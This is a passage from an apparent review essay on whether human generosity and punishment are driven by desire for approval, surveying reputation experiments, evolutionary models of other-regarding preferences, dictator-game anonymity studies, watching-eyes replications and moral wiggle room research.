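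Larger contributors received higher ratings when contributions were public (a correlation of 0.60) but not when they were private (−0.13). In the public groups, 82 percent of choices for leader went to the largest contributor, compared with 36 percent in the private groups, about what chance would produce among three people. In the second round, students gave an average of 68 pence in the public groups and 57 pence in the private groups.

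A second experiment reversed the task. Students in 50 groups of three could each take money from a pot of 500 pence, but nobody got anything if the group took more than 500 in total. The member who took least received an average status rating of 5.2 out of 7, against 3.9 for the member who took most. Students also rated how much they wanted each member as a partner in a later task, giving 5.8 to the one who took least and 3.2 to the one who took most. The average amount taken fell from 142 to 126 pence in the next round. Hardy and Van Vugt attribute the drop to visibility, but choices were public in every group, so the students may simply have learned to avoid emptying the pot.

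These ratings don't separate approval from status very well. They are closer to approval, because a student could give both of her partners a 7, whereas only one person can be leader. The most generous students earned less money in both experiments, and Hardy and Van Vugt did not measure whether these students' new standing later made up the loss.

In *Groups Reward Individual Sacrifice* (2009), the sociologist Robb Willer found that people who contributed more to a group gained status and influence, and that other members cooperated with them more and gave them more valuable gifts. In another experiment, participants who had received status for contributing later contributed more. They also came to view the group more favorably, so they may have given more because they wanted more status or because they liked the group better.

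In another experiment in *Giving for Glory*, fifty-seven students played with a computer, believing it was three other people. Some were randomly chosen as group coordinators. Coordinators invested their money in the group 81 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for ordinary members. If the students had only wanted to rise in rank, ordinary members would seem to have had more to gain from giving. But coordinators may have been protecting their rank, or may have felt responsible for the group. The published version of this work, *Nice Guys Finish First*, reports a different third experiment, in which status rewards grew as altruism became more costly. Costly signaling predicts this, but people might also respect larger sacrifices more because they find them more admirable.

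### Punishing wrongdoers to look trustworthy

People also punish those who have mistreated someone else, even when they lose something by doing so. In *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) propose that punishers gain by showing that they would not mistreat others themselves. In their model, one person decides whether to trust a stranger who may be trustworthy or exploitative. Trustworthy people more often lose little by punishing, for instance because the victims they defend are likely to return the favor in a continuing relationship.

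Suppose half of all strangers are trustworthy, and that a person gains $10 by trusting a trustworthy stranger and loses $20 by trusting an exploitative one. Trusting a random stranger then loses $5 on average. Suppose also that punishing is easy enough to be worthwhile for 40 percent of trustworthy people and 10 percent of exploitative ones. Then 80 percent of punishers are trustworthy, and trusting a punisher gains $4 on average. Punishing benefits the punisher if the reward for being trusted outweighs the burden of punishing.

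Helping can be a better signal than punishing. Suppose that helping is easy enough for 80 percent of trustworthy people and 10 percent of exploitative ones, and that how hard a person finds helping is independent of how hard she finds punishing. If someone could have done both but only punished, the probability that she is trustworthy drops to 47 percent, and the chooser does better to turn her away. Jordan and colleagues therefore predicted that people would punish less, and gain less trust by punishing, when they also had a chance to help.

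An online experiment tested this with about 400 pairs of people in each of three conditions. The first member of each pair had a chance to punish a selfish person, to share money with a stranger, or both. The second member learned what the first had done and then decided how much money to send them. The experimenters tripled this amount, and the first member decided how much to return.

| | Only punishing possible | Punishing and helping possible | Only helping possible |
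|---|---|---|---|
| Share who punished | 41% | 30% | – |
| Extra money sent to punishers | 16 points | 4 points | – |
| Extra money returned by punishers | 8 points | −0.3 points | – |
| Share who helped | – | 82% | 81% |
| Extra money sent to helpers | – | 37 points | 39 points |
| Extra money returned by helpers | – | 22 points | 25 points |

The extra amounts are percentage-point differences from people who did not punish or did not help. When punishing was the only signal, punishers did return more, so choosers were right to trust them. In a separate experiment, Jordan and colleagues checked whether choosers were merely afraid of punishers. They replaced the trust game with a game where the other person could reject a low offer at a cost to both sides, so a willingness to retaliate mattered. Punishers' advantage in that game was only 3 points.

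The fall in punishment from 41 to 30 percent is more direct evidence about motive, because punishing did the same harm to the wrongdoer in both conditions and only its value as a signal had changed. Having the chance to punish did not make people help less, which is some evidence against the alternative explanation that helpers punished less because they felt they had already done their share. Some of the punishers therefore seem to have been sensitive to their reputation. They may not have been aware of this. Jordan and colleagues point out that people may punish out of sincere outrage, and that a habit that usually benefits them may carry over to situations where nobody is watching.

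### When doing more good costs approval

Laboratory experiments have found something similar to Raihani and Power's cases of generous people who lose their good name. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter had students in 16 participant pools around the world play a contribution game in which they could pay to reduce each other's earnings. Players everywhere punished people who gave less than they did. In some places, including Athens and Muscat, they also often punished people who gave more. Some of those who punished high contributors may have been taking revenge, because a low contributor who had been punished could guess that a high contributor was responsible.

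Revenge can't explain all hostility to generous people. Parks and Stone (2010) found in *The Desire to Expel Unselfish Members from the Group* that participants often wanted to remove a member who gave a lot and took little. Some said this person made the rest of them look bad, and others said the person was breaking the group's norms. In *Do-Gooder Derogation*, Minson and Monin (2012) asked meat-eaters for words they associated with vegetarians, and 47 percent offered negative ones. Those who expected vegetarians to feel morally superior tended to choose harsher words.

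Generosity can also raise one kind of status while lowering another. In Kellogg Insight's *Nice Guys Finish Last*, the psychologist Robert Livingston argues that giving to a group increases a person's prestige but makes her look less tough, which reduces her dominance. He thinks nice people often lose out in competitive settings.

This resentment helps distinguish a desire for approval from a desire to help. Someone who wants only approval should give no more than the amount at which admiration turns to resentment, while someone who wants to help has no reason to stop there unless resentment makes her less effective. The experiments just described measured observers' reactions but did not test whether givers foresee them and hold back. Dissenters and whistleblowers provide more direct evidence, since they often expect disapproval and act anyway.

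### Generosity without an expected return

Even where moral conduct reliably improves reputation and status, that benefit could explain why people evolved to behave morally without being their motive. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, demonstrate this difference between evolutionary cause and motive with simulated agents that evolve to be generous to partners they do not expect to meet again.

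The agents play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both refuse. An agent that cooperates loses 1 unit and its partner gains 3. In the main examples, half of the pairs play one round and the rest play several. Each agent sees an imperfect clue about which kind of pair it is in and works out which is more likely. Agents that choose to cooperate do so in the first round and then copy their partner's previous move, while the others never cooperate.

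Each simulation runs for 10,000 generations of 500 agents, which reproduce in proportion to their earnings. At the start, agents almost never cooperate when they believe they will meet a partner only once. In one set of runs, that belief is wrong 16 percent of the time. Agents who hold it evolve to cooperate 87 percent of the time if repeated pairings average five rounds, and 96 percent of the time if they average ten. With better clues, the belief is wrong only 7 percent of the time, but agents who hold it still cooperate 47 percent of the time when repeated pairings average ten rounds.

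If the partners never meet again, cooperating loses 1 unit. If the meeting is the first of ten with a cooperative partner, mutual cooperation earns 20 units, while refusing earns 3 in the first round and nothing afterward, so cooperating gains 17. When the chance of repeated meetings is 16 percent, the expected gain from cooperating is 2.72 units and the expected loss is 0.84. At 7 percent, the figures are 1.19 and 0.93, so cooperating is still slightly better. These sums assume that the partner in a repeated pairing cooperates, which becomes more likely as cooperation spreads.

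Delton and colleagues also ran a version in which agents always refuse to cooperate if they believe a meeting is one-time, but the amount of evidence they need to believe this can evolve. The agents become very hard to convince, so they cooperate in about 60 percent of meetings that really are one-time and refuse in only 1 percent of those that are not.

The two versions produce similar conduct from different motives. The first agent is generous without expecting a return, while the second helps only when it expects one, which it does too often. An observer who sees only their conduct can explain it by an unselfish goal or by a selfish goal and a mistaken belief, which is the problem Mindermann and Armstrong raised. In a reply to a critical comment on their paper, Delton and colleagues wrote that a psychology that is generous without anticipating payoffs is "anything but Machiavellian". That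 is true of the first agent, but the second is Machiavellian because it helps only for an expected return.

The simulations do not include reputation among third parties, because only an agent's partner sees what it does. But Delton and colleagues suggest that the same reasoning applies to being seen. A person who thinks she is alone may be wrong, and getting caught in a betrayal could harm her far more than an unnecessary kindness would. Selection might then have produced people who are kind in private because they care about others, because they are slow to believe that they are alone, or because they always imagine an observer. The simulations show that such generosity could have evolved from reciprocity, at least where cooperation brought large benefits or relationships lasted a long time, but they do not show which of these reasons explains people's kindness.

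### Which preferences survive selection

Other theorists let the goals themselves evolve. In these models, agents pursue what they want, but reproduce according to what they materially gain. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, ask when selection favors wanting other people to do well or badly. In their main example, two players choose levels of effort a₁ and a₂, and player 1 gains

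u₁ = a₁(κa₂ + m − a₁)

Here κ is positive if each player's effort helps the other and negative if it harms the other, and m is a fixed positive number. Each player wants to maximize her own payoff plus α times the other's, so a positive α means altruism and a negative α means spite. Earlier work found that when players know each other's preferences, selection favors α = κ/(2 − κ).

If κ is 0.5, for example, α is one-third, so each player cares a third as much about the other's payoff as about her own. When m is 1, two such players each earn about 0.47, while two selfish players each earn about 0.44. Altruism raises a player's payoff because the other player can see it and responds with more effort. If κ is −0.5, α is −0.2, and the players evolve to be mildly spiteful.

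This result no longer holds if players can also commit to a fixed level of effort and ignore each other's preferences. DiGiovanni and colleagues then add a penalty for complexity. In a single game, any penalty for calculating a best response, however small, favors an agent that always makes the same choice without calculating. Across many games, though, that agent has to learn a separate choice for each, while an agent with a goal can apply it to all of them. In simulations with two games, a large enough penalty for each extra choice led to altruistic or spiteful agents, depending on how often effort helped or harmed others.

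The model gives a reason to expect organisms to have short goals, as assumed in a simplicity-weighted score. It isn't evidence for approval in particular, because the short goal that evolves is concern for another's payoff, with its strength set by a single number. The model is also weak evidence about human evolution. In the simulations that measured how altruistic or spiteful the agents became, the penalty for an extra choice was 100 or 200 times the penalty for calculating, and DiGiovanni and colleagues grant that the penalty needed may look unrealistically large.

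*The Evolutionary Stability of Moral Foundations* (Avataneo, Norman and Persico, 2025) compares a wider range of motives. It starts from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory that moral judgments rest on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and represents each as a bonus a player gets from certain outcomes. Care, for instance, rewards outcomes that are good for the partner. Authority rewards doing better than the partner, so it is the closest of the five to a desire for status. A preference counts as stable if people who have it do at least as well as any small group of newcomers with different preferences.

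All five preferences are stable in some games, and fairness and loyalty are stable in every type of game that has a stable preference. Authority is the only one that is not stable in the prisoner's dilemma. A player who wants to do better than her partner has an extra reason not to cooperate. If everyone is like this, newcomers who recognize each other and cooperate only among themselves will earn more.

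The morality that survives in this game must also have the right strength. Suppose two cooperators earn 3 each, two refusers earn 1 each, and someone who refuses while the other cooperates earns 5 and leaves the other with 0. A moral bonus for mutual cooperation must be at least 2, or a player will prefer to exploit a cooperative partner. But if the bonus is 2.5, she will keep cooperating with a newcomer who cheats 5 percent of the time. The newcomer then averages 3.1 against her, more than the 3 that each of two honest players earns, and can spread. The bonus must therefore be exactly 2. Avataneo and colleagues conclude that "turn the other cheek" can be stable only up to a point.

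These results depend on people being able to see each other's morals. Avataneo and colleagues cite evidence that they often can, including an experiment in which strangers predicted each other's cooperation better after talking for as little as ten minutes. But when the economists let each player occasionally and independently misread the other, no preference was stable in the prisoner's dilemma. The argument against authority also relies on newcomers who treat each other differently from how they treat everyone else, and DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that such a flexible strategy may be too complex to spread.

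Even if the argument holds, it counts mainly against a desire to have more than others. Avataneo and colleagues acknowledge that their version of authority leaves out respect and deference, and the students in Hardy and Van Vugt's experiments gained standing by ending up with less money than their partners. A desire for prestige could therefore lead people to cooperate where a desire for advantage would make them refuse. Neither model includes prestige or approval as a possible goal. A theorist who added one would also have to model what the audience admires and how that evolves along with the desire to be admired.

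## Laboratory experiments that vary who can see

An experimenter can measure how much an audience matters by giving two groups of people the same choice and letting others see or identify the people in only one group. The difference in moral conduct between the groups is the observability effect. If only visibility changes, helping benefits the recipient equally in both groups, so concern for recipients alone would not produce a difference.

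### Gifts that nobody could trace

Most dictator games hide the giver's name from the recipient but not from the experimenter. In *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, the economists Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991) suspected that a student might share $10 with a stranger to avoid looking greedy to the researchers, or because she hoped they would invite her back. They therefore designed a double-blind procedure, in which neither the recipient nor the experimenter can find out who gave what.

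A student acting as monitor gave an unmarked envelope to each of 14 other students in one room. Twelve of the envelopes contained ten $1 bills and ten blank slips of paper, and two contained only blank slips. Each student opened the envelope inside a large cardboard box, pocketed ten pieces of paper in any combination of bills and slips, and sealed up the other ten, so all the envelopes felt equally thick. The monitor then took them to another room and gave one to each of 14 strangers. A stranger who found only blank slips could not tell whether somebody had kept all the money or the envelope had never held any.

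Two-thirds of the 36 students who had money to divide left nothing, and 84 percent left $1 or less. Four left $3 or more, including two who left half and one who left $9. In the ordinary version of the game, about 20 percent of givers offered $4 or more. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that generosity in these games may come from "a social concern for what others may think" rather than a taste for fairness.

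Another of their treatments complicates that conclusion. Students earned the right to divide the money by doing well on a current-events quiz, and the instructions described the division as a seller naming a price. The experimenter could still see every choice, but only 4 percent of these students gave $4 and none gave $5. Their gifts did not differ significantly from those in the double-blind treatment (p = 0.09). They may have thought that they deserved the money, or that anyone watching would think so. Either way, giving can fall steeply without any change in who can see the choices. The double-blind procedure may also have changed more than visibility, because students could have taken the cardboard box and blank paper as a sign that the experimenters expected them to take the cash.

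A follow-up in 1996 removed the anonymity protections a few at a time, according to EconPort's *Social Distance and Other-Regarding Behaviors in Dictator Games*. The second of its four versions dropped the paid monitor and the all-blank envelopes. In the third, students took their envelopes to the experimenter, who opened them and recorded each person's gift. In the fourth, students wrote their decisions on a form and collected their money directly from the experimenter. Offers rose as anonymity weakened, although most differences between pairs of versions were not statistically significant. Hoffman, McCabe and Smith (1999), replying to critics, reported that in the double-blind games more than 60 percent of givers kept everything and none gave half.

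In a comment on the 1996 paper, Bohnet and Frey disputed its explanation that less social distance brings norms of reciprocity to mind. In their own experiments, givers could identify the recipient and learn something about them, but the recipient could not identify the giver. The average gift rose to 52 percent of the money, and about 40 percent of givers gave away more than half. Because recipients did not know who had given them the money, sympathy for a specific person seems to explain the increase better than a desire for the recipient's approval.

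Later researchers tested the experimenter's influence more directly. Barmettler, Fehr and Zehnder (2011), in *Big Experimenter Is Watching You! Anonymity and Prosocial Behavior in the Laboratory*, noted that earlier comparisons often changed several things at once. They made the same change in anonymity in three common games and found no significant effect in any. Vorlaufer (2019), in *Effects of double-anonymity on pro- and anti-social behavior*, had 480 people in rural Namibia play a dictator game and a game in which they could destroy another player's money. Strict anonymity toward the experimenter did not change their behavior, though revealing decisions to the experimenter made a difference in one of two treatments. *Anonymity versus Privacy in the Dictator Game* found that revealing givers' decisions to recipients also had no substantial effect on giving.

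The main contrary result comes from Franzen and Pointner (2012), in *Anonymity in the dictator game revisited*. They used the randomized response technique, in which chance determines some of the responses, so nobody can infer a person's own choice from the result. In two experiments with 290 people, giving fell to negligible amounts compared with the standard double-blind game. Perhaps people in the standard game had not fully trusted the envelopes to hide their choices. But a chance device can also make people feel less responsible for an outcome, so the drop may not be due to anonymity alone.

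These disagreements make it hard to say how much people give when they are sure that nobody knows. Christoph Engel's 2011 analysis of published dictator games found that people gave away about 28 percent of the money on average, and that somewhat more than a third gave nothing. A reanalysis by Zhang and Ortmann, listed in FORRT's *Dictator games*, confirmed his results except on the effect of letting players take money from the other person as well as give it. Engel had found no significant effect, while Zhang and Ortmann found a substantial one. *Smile, Dictator, You're on Camera* (2017) describes two experiments in which the option to take money significantly reduced gifts. Some people who give $2 when they can only choose how much to give may therefore be responding to how the choice is set up. The same paper reports the lowest level of generosity, with 97 percent of players keeping everything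 when they were anonymous, had earned the money and were dividing a large sum.

### How large the effect is on average

In *Does observability affect prosociality?* (2018), Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson pooled 134 effects from 117 papers, with 788,164 participants. The papers covered donations, volunteering, voting and blood donation as well as economic games. The average correlation between being observed and helping was r = 0.141 (95 percent confidence interval 0.106 to 0.175). A correlation of 0 would mean that being observed made no difference, and 1 would mean that it completely determined who helped.

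An r of 0.141 is easier to judge as a share of people. If half of the participants are observed and half of all participants help, it means that 57 out of 100 help when observed and 43 out of 100 when not. For amounts of money, r first has to become a difference in standard deviations:

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.282 / 0.990 ≈ 0.285

In one recent $10 dictator game, described below, the standard deviation of gifts was $2, so an effect of 0.285 standard deviations would be about 57 cents. If people gave $4 in secret, they would give $4.57 in public, and being seen would account for about an eighth of the public gift. If we count people instead of dollars, being seen would account for 14 of the 57 who help in public, or about a quarter. The approval of actual observers is not the largest motive in the average experiment by either measure, though an experimenter could often still see the choices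 of the "unobserved" group.

Bradley and colleagues estimated that the true effect varies between studies with a standard deviation of 0.179, which is larger than the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about 95 percent of them lie between r = −0.21 and r = 0.46, and an audience makes people less helpful in roughly one study in five. Some conditions were associated with much larger effects than others. The table converts each correlation to money as above, assuming a standard deviation of $2.

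| What differs between studies | Smaller effect | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Who is watching | Nobody, though people may feel watched: r = 0.100 ($0.40) | Onlookers who take no part: r = 0.352 ($1.50) |
| Whether the choice can affect how others treat the person later in the experiment | No: r = 0.119 ($0.48) | Yes: r = 0.248 ($1.02) |
| Number of decisions | One: r = 0.106 ($0.43) | Repeated: r = 0.269 ($1.12) |
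| Type of game | Dividing money, usually in pairs: r = 0.119 ($0.48) | Contributing to a group: r = 0.251 ($1.04) |
| Setting | Outside the laboratory: r = 0.077 ($0.31) | Laboratory: r = 0.170 ($0.69) |

The larger effects in repeated games and in choices with consequences suggest that people want the later benefits of a reputation. When Bradley and colleagues put all the significant conditions into one analysis, only repetition still predicted a larger effect, so the other differences may partly arise because the same studies met several of these conditions. But later benefits can't be the whole explanation, because an audience still had some effect when people's choices could not influence how anyone treated them in the experiment. Revealing only a participant's ID number had about the same effect (0.167) as revealing a name or face (0.172), although a number is of little use to anyone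 after the session ends.

The largest effect came from onlookers who took no part in the game, although Bradley and colleagues had predicted that fellow players would have the most influence because they can reward and punish. In one of the experiments with onlookers, they stood directly behind the players and watched them choose. The result looks more like a wish to avoid disapproval for its own sake than a calculation about future favors, though players may have worried about meeting the onlookers later. The estimate for onlookers is also based on only 12 effects.

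### Pictures of watching eyes

If people are always on guard for their reputations, even a false sign of an audience might make them more generous. Haley and Fessler reported in 2005 that people gave more in an anonymous dictator game when their computer screens showed a pair of stylized eyes. The following year, Bateson, Nettle and Roberts found that members of a university department paid nearly three times as much into an honesty box for drinks when the price list had a picture of eyes above it instead of flowers. These results were popular partly because they seemed to explain why people are kind even when they are anonymous. If a picture of eyes could trigger concern for reputation, so could many other things in a laboratory where nobody was watching.

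Other researchers then had trouble finding the effect. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, psychologist Stefanie Northover describes two meta-analyses that she and her colleagues conducted. Pictures of eyes had no significant effect on the amount people gave (26 experiments, 2,732 participants) or on the share of people who gave anything (27 experiments, 19,512 participants).

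Northover also lists conditions under which individual studies had found an effect. Pictures of eyes influenced men but not women, or worked only when people were dealing with members of their own group, or only when the picture appeared briefly. They worked in one study when few people were around and in another when many were. Researchers had rarely replicated these findings. A theory that needs a new condition for each experiment has the adjustable parameters that Harsanyi warned about, though Northover notes that her meta-analyses did not test these conditions.

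Bradley and colleagues did find a small effect of feeling watched (the 0.100 in the table), but their category included more than pictures of eyes. In one experiment, for example, people completed sentences meant to put them in a public or private frame of mind. The category also included some studies that Northover's team had left out for reporting only aggregate results.

In a preregistered 2021 study, *No effect of 'watching eyes'*, Rotella, Sparks and colleagues tested both real observation and images of eyes. They gave 355 Canadian students $10 each to divide with another participant. One group saw eyes on the screen just before choosing, and another saw a blank background. A third, public group wore numbered lanyards and knew that a board would display each number and decision at the end of the session. The size of the gifts did not differ significantly between the three groups. Only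 the public group felt more observed than the blank-screen group, rating their agreement that someone was watching at 3.6 out of 7, compared with 2.7.

This result is evidence against an effect of pictures of eyes, but only weak evidence against an effect of real observation. About 62 percent of the students gave half of the money in public, compared with 54 percent in private. That gap of nearly 9 points is close to what the average correlation for one-off decisions would predict. An experiment with 100 students in public and 230 in private would miss a true effect of that size more than half the time. Many students also gave exactly $5 in every condition, which left little room for an audience to increase their gifts.

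Students' general attitude toward sharing predicted their gifts better than visibility did. Earlier in the term, many of them had answered nine hypothetical questions about dividing points with a stranger. Those who consistently preferred equal shares later gave $4.33 on average, while those who preferred to maximize their own points gave $3.29. That $1.04 difference is nearly twice the estimated effect of an average audience, which was 57 cents. In private, the students who preferred equal shares gave $4.26, so most of their generosity did not depend on classmates seeing it. Rotella and colleagues could match only 189 students' questionnaires to their gifts, too few to tell whether selfish people respond more to an audience.

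The most recent evidence is also mostly negative. *Imagined eye cue increased altruistic behavior toward charity instead of stranger* (2025) reports an effect on gifts to a charity but not to an individual. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Watching-Eyes Effect in the Ultimatum Game*, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. In two online studies with 260 and 256 people, players saw either the Eye of Horus, an ancient Egyptian symbol, or a cloud. In the second study, 75 percent of proposers who saw the eye offered an equal split, compared with 89 percent of those who saw the cloud, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The game is an imperfect test, because a purely selfish proposer may offer half to avoid rejection. Still, little evidence now supports the idea that a picture of eyes reliably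 makes people more generous.

### When a good deed loses its value as a signal

An experimenter can also keep the audience and change what it is likely to infer about a person. In Bénabou and Tirole's equation, the esteem a person receives depends on what observers infer about her motives. Paying her to help gives her another reason to do it, but it also makes her help weaker evidence that she cares about the cause. The payment should therefore increase her effort less when people are watching.

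Dan Ariely, Anat Bracha and Stephan Meier tested this prediction in *Doing Good or Doing Well?* (2009). Students raised money for a charity by repeatedly pressing two keys on a keyboard. Some worked privately, while others knew they would have to tell the rest of the group how much they had raised. In each condition, some students also earned money for themselves. Without this payment, students worked harder in public than in private. Payment increased their effort in private but not in public.

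This is better evidence about motive than a simple comparison of public and private effort. Greater alertness might explain why people work harder in front of an audience, but not why payment stopped increasing their effort there. The charity also benefited from each key press in the same way in every condition, so the students seem to have cared about how their effort looked. They also worked for the charity when they had neither an audience nor a payment, although pressing keys for a few minutes is a small sacrifice.

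Moral licensing is the tendency to behave worse after doing something good, as if one had earned permission. People may do this because they have proved their goodness to themselves or because they have proved it to others. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) compared these explanations using 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. After correction for publication bias, a good deed worsened later behavior by an estimated 0.51 standard deviations when other people could observe the participants, and had essentially no effect (−0.01) when nobody could.

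This pattern fits the desire for a good reputation, since a lapse matters less to a person who wants approval once others think well of her. It fits self-image less well, since someone who had proved her goodness to herself should relax in private too. But the pattern comes from comparing different experiments, not from randomly assigning people to be observed or unobserved, so other differences could explain it. For instance, many of the unobserved experiments took place online. The psychologists call the evidence on self-image inconclusive.

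Economists have also run experiments in which a gift doesn't benefit its recipient. In one design, the experimenters reduce their own donation to a charity by $1 for every $1 a participant gives, so the charity ends up with the same amount whatever she does. *It's not you (well, it is a bit you), it's me* reports that about half the participants in the original experiment gave anyway, and that gifts averaged roughly 20 percent of the money they had. People who understood the rules can't have been trying to increase the charity's income. They may have wanted to look generous, to feel generous or to do their part, but this design alone can't separate those motives.

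### Reputation habits in private

Some people still give or punish in secret, and defenders of the approval hypothesis explain this as a habit. People we know can find out about most of what we do in everyday life, so we may learn to protect our reputation and keep doing so even when nobody will find out. Hoffman, McCabe and Smith made an early version of this argument in 1996. As EconPort quotes them, people bring their "ongoing repeated game experience and reputations from the world into the laboratory".

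A person with a habit may know that she is alone and still act as she usually does because she hasn't stopped to think, whereas Delton's simulated agents were slow to believe that a meeting was one-time.

Jillian Jordan and David Rand tested the habit explanation in *Signaling When No One Is Watching* (2020). As in the earlier experiments, some participants could only punish a selfish person, while others could also share money. This time, the decisions were anonymous and the participants would never interact again. Punishing could not improve anyone's reputation, so a calculating person would have had no reason to treat the two situations differently. Participants still reported less outrage at selfishness when they could also share, in experiments with a total of 8,440 people, and they punished less, in experiments with 6,076.

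The anonymous participants therefore behaved as if punishment still had some value as a signal. Jordan and Rand also compared people who tend to deliberate with people who tend to follow their first reaction. In the anonymous punishment experiments, the chance to share had a larger effect on the less deliberative people, as expected if the effect came from a habit that reflection can correct. When reputation was at stake, less deliberative people were not more sensitive to it. This also makes sense, because reflection would then give everyone a reason to care about signaling.

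The main result has other possible explanations. Someone who has shared may feel that she has done her part, and someone who has refused to share may feel like a hypocrite if she punishes selfishness. Jordan and Rand found some evidence against hypocrisy as the full explanation. Self-image is harder to rule out, because a person who has just shared has less need to prove to herself that she is good. Even if reputation habits explain the whole difference between the two conditions, they need not explain the punishment that remained when people could also share.

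The habit explanation is worth taking seriously only if some evidence could count against it. If people are generous in anonymous experiments because they suspect someone is watching, those with stronger suspicions should give more. Rotella and colleagues found no correlation between how observed their students felt and how much they gave. This is evidence against the idea that suspicion drives giving, but not against a habit that operates regardless of what people believe.

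If cooperation is a habit, it should weaken when people have time to think or get used to being anonymous. McAuliffe and colleagues reported in 2018 that experience with anonymous interactions did reduce intuitive cooperation. The evidence on thinking time is less favorable to this explanation. An influential experiment had found that people cooperated more when they had to decide quickly, but when 21 laboratories repeated it in 2017, they found almost no difference overall.

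The double-blind envelopes seemed to reduce generosity a great deal, so the habit must depend at least partly on circumstances. But Barmettler and colleagues found no significant effect of a similar change, and pictures of eyes do not seem to trigger the habit. It may be that only very convincing privacy suppresses the habit and only a real audience strengthens it, but anyone who defends the explanation this way has to specify how convincing the privacy is before seeing how much people give.

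A fairer test would keep everyone anonymous and separately vary how admirable a gift would look and how much it would help. Jordan and Rand varied something close to the first. If reputation habits explain most private kindness, people should keep choosing the gift an audience would have admired, even when a less impressive one would do more good. It would count against the habit explanation if private givers switched to the more useful gift regardless of how it would have looked.

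## Experiments that offer people an excuse or a way not to know

Experiments can also study motives by offering people an easy way to avoid looking bad. The offer does nothing for the recipient, so people who want the recipient to do well have no use for it, while people who give to look generous, to others or to themselves, should welcome it.

### Choosing not to know

In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang used "moral wiggle room" to mean the features of a situation that let people act selfishly without appearing selfish. In their main experiment, as Spiekermann describes it in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (2013), a player chose between A and B, which paid the player and an anonymous recipient one of two sets of amounts.

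| Choice | When interests conflict | When interests agree |
|---|---|---|
| A | Player $6, recipient $1 | Player $6, recipient $5 |
| B | Player $5, recipient $5 | Player $5, recipient $1 |

Some players knew that their interests conflicted with the recipient's, and 74 percent of them chose B, giving up $1 so that the recipient gained $4. Other players knew only that there was an even chance of this conflict, and they could click a button to find out for free. Forty-four percent did not click, and 86 percent of those chose A, which paid them $1 more than B.

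Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, suspected that some people had skipped the button because clicking took effort and delayed their payment, or because failing to act seemed less blameworthy than acting. They replaced the button with two folders, one that revealed the recipient's payments and one that did not, so either choice took the same effort. They also used a double-blind procedure. The table covers players whose interests actually conflicted with the recipient's.

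| Share choosing the selfish option, A | Dana, Weber and Kuang | Larson and Capra |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone had the information | 26% | 22% |
| Players could avoid the information | 63% | 78% |
| Only those who chose to look | 25% | 60% |

Only 27 people made choices in the second experiment, so the 60 percent comes from a handful of players, but the main result is the same in both experiments. In the original, the chance to stay ignorant cut the share of fair choices from 74 to 37 percent. A player who cared only about how the money was divided would always have looked, since looking was free and could lead to a better division. But the 37 percent who chose fairly had all looked first, and then gave up a dollar even though not looking would have given them an excuse to keep it.

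The players in both groups were anonymous, so they could not have expected to gain later from a good reputation. They may still have cared what the recipient thought of them. A recipient who got $1 could think badly of whoever had chosen it, but would think less badly of someone who might not have known what the recipient would get. Perhaps people dislike a stranger's disapproval even when the stranger does not know who they are.

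### Paying to avoid being asked

Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, gave 61 students $10 each to divide with an anonymous stranger. After each student had decided, but before the stranger had heard about the game, the experimenters offered to let the student take $9 and leave instead. The stranger would then get nothing and never learn that there had been money to share.

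Twenty of the 61 students accepted the $9, including 17 of the 43 who had decided to give something. Anyone who cared only about money, whether her own or the stranger's, should have refused, because a selfish student does better by keeping all $10 and a generous one does better by keeping $9 and giving the stranger $1.

The students who left might have wanted to escape a hard decision, or thought the experimenters wanted them to leave. To check, Dana and colleagues had 24 other students play a private version in which the stranger would never hear about the game. Any gift came with a note that thanked him for his time and called the money an additional payment. The decision was just as hard and the offer to leave was the same, but only one student accepted it.

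This is evidence against self-image as the reason for leaving, since a student who wanted to think well of herself faced the same dilemma in both versions. The versions differed in whether the stranger would know. The students who left seem to have wanted to avoid his disapproval for its own sake, although some may have wanted to spare him disappointment.

Dana and colleagues offer a simple utility function for this motive:

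U = X − m − α·|μ − m|

X is the money the student starts with, m is her gift, μ is the gift she thinks the stranger expects, and α is how much she minds departing from his expectation. Suppose X is 10 and μ is 5. Keeping everything is worth 10 − 5α to her and giving half is worth 5. Leaving is worth 9, because a stranger who knows nothing expects nothing. She will therefore leave whenever α is above 0.2. If she could not leave, she would give half only if α were above 1. (Other economists, including James Andreoni and Douglas Bernheim, model what an audience infers about the giver instead of what it expects.)

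According to this function, everyone who gives would rather take the $9 and leave. But 26 of the 61 students decided to give and then turned down the $9, so they can't have wanted only to meet the stranger's expectations. In the private version, 13 of the 24 students gave something.

The amounts given allow a rough estimate of how much each motive contributed. The 61 students originally planned to give $2.49 on average. If those who left count as giving nothing, the average falls to about $1.54. In the private version it was $1.79. So students gave between 60 and 75 percent as much when they could keep the stranger from knowing. The experimenters could still see what each student gave, which may have raised these figures. *Giving in Dictator Games* (Koch and Normann, 2006) went further by combining a double-blind procedure with recipients who did not know where the money came from or even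 that they were in an experiment, and some people still gave.

People can also mislead a stranger about how generous they have been. Spiekermann describes an experiment in which Ockenfels and Werner recruited 701 members of the public through a German newspaper's website. Each player decided how to divide €1,000 or €3,000. A player with €3,000 could give €500, a sixth of the money, and hope that the recipient would take it for half of €1,000. When recipients would not learn the true sum, 7.6 percent of players gave €500, compared with 2.6 percent when recipients would learn it, so about one player in twenty was willing to mislead the recipient in this way.

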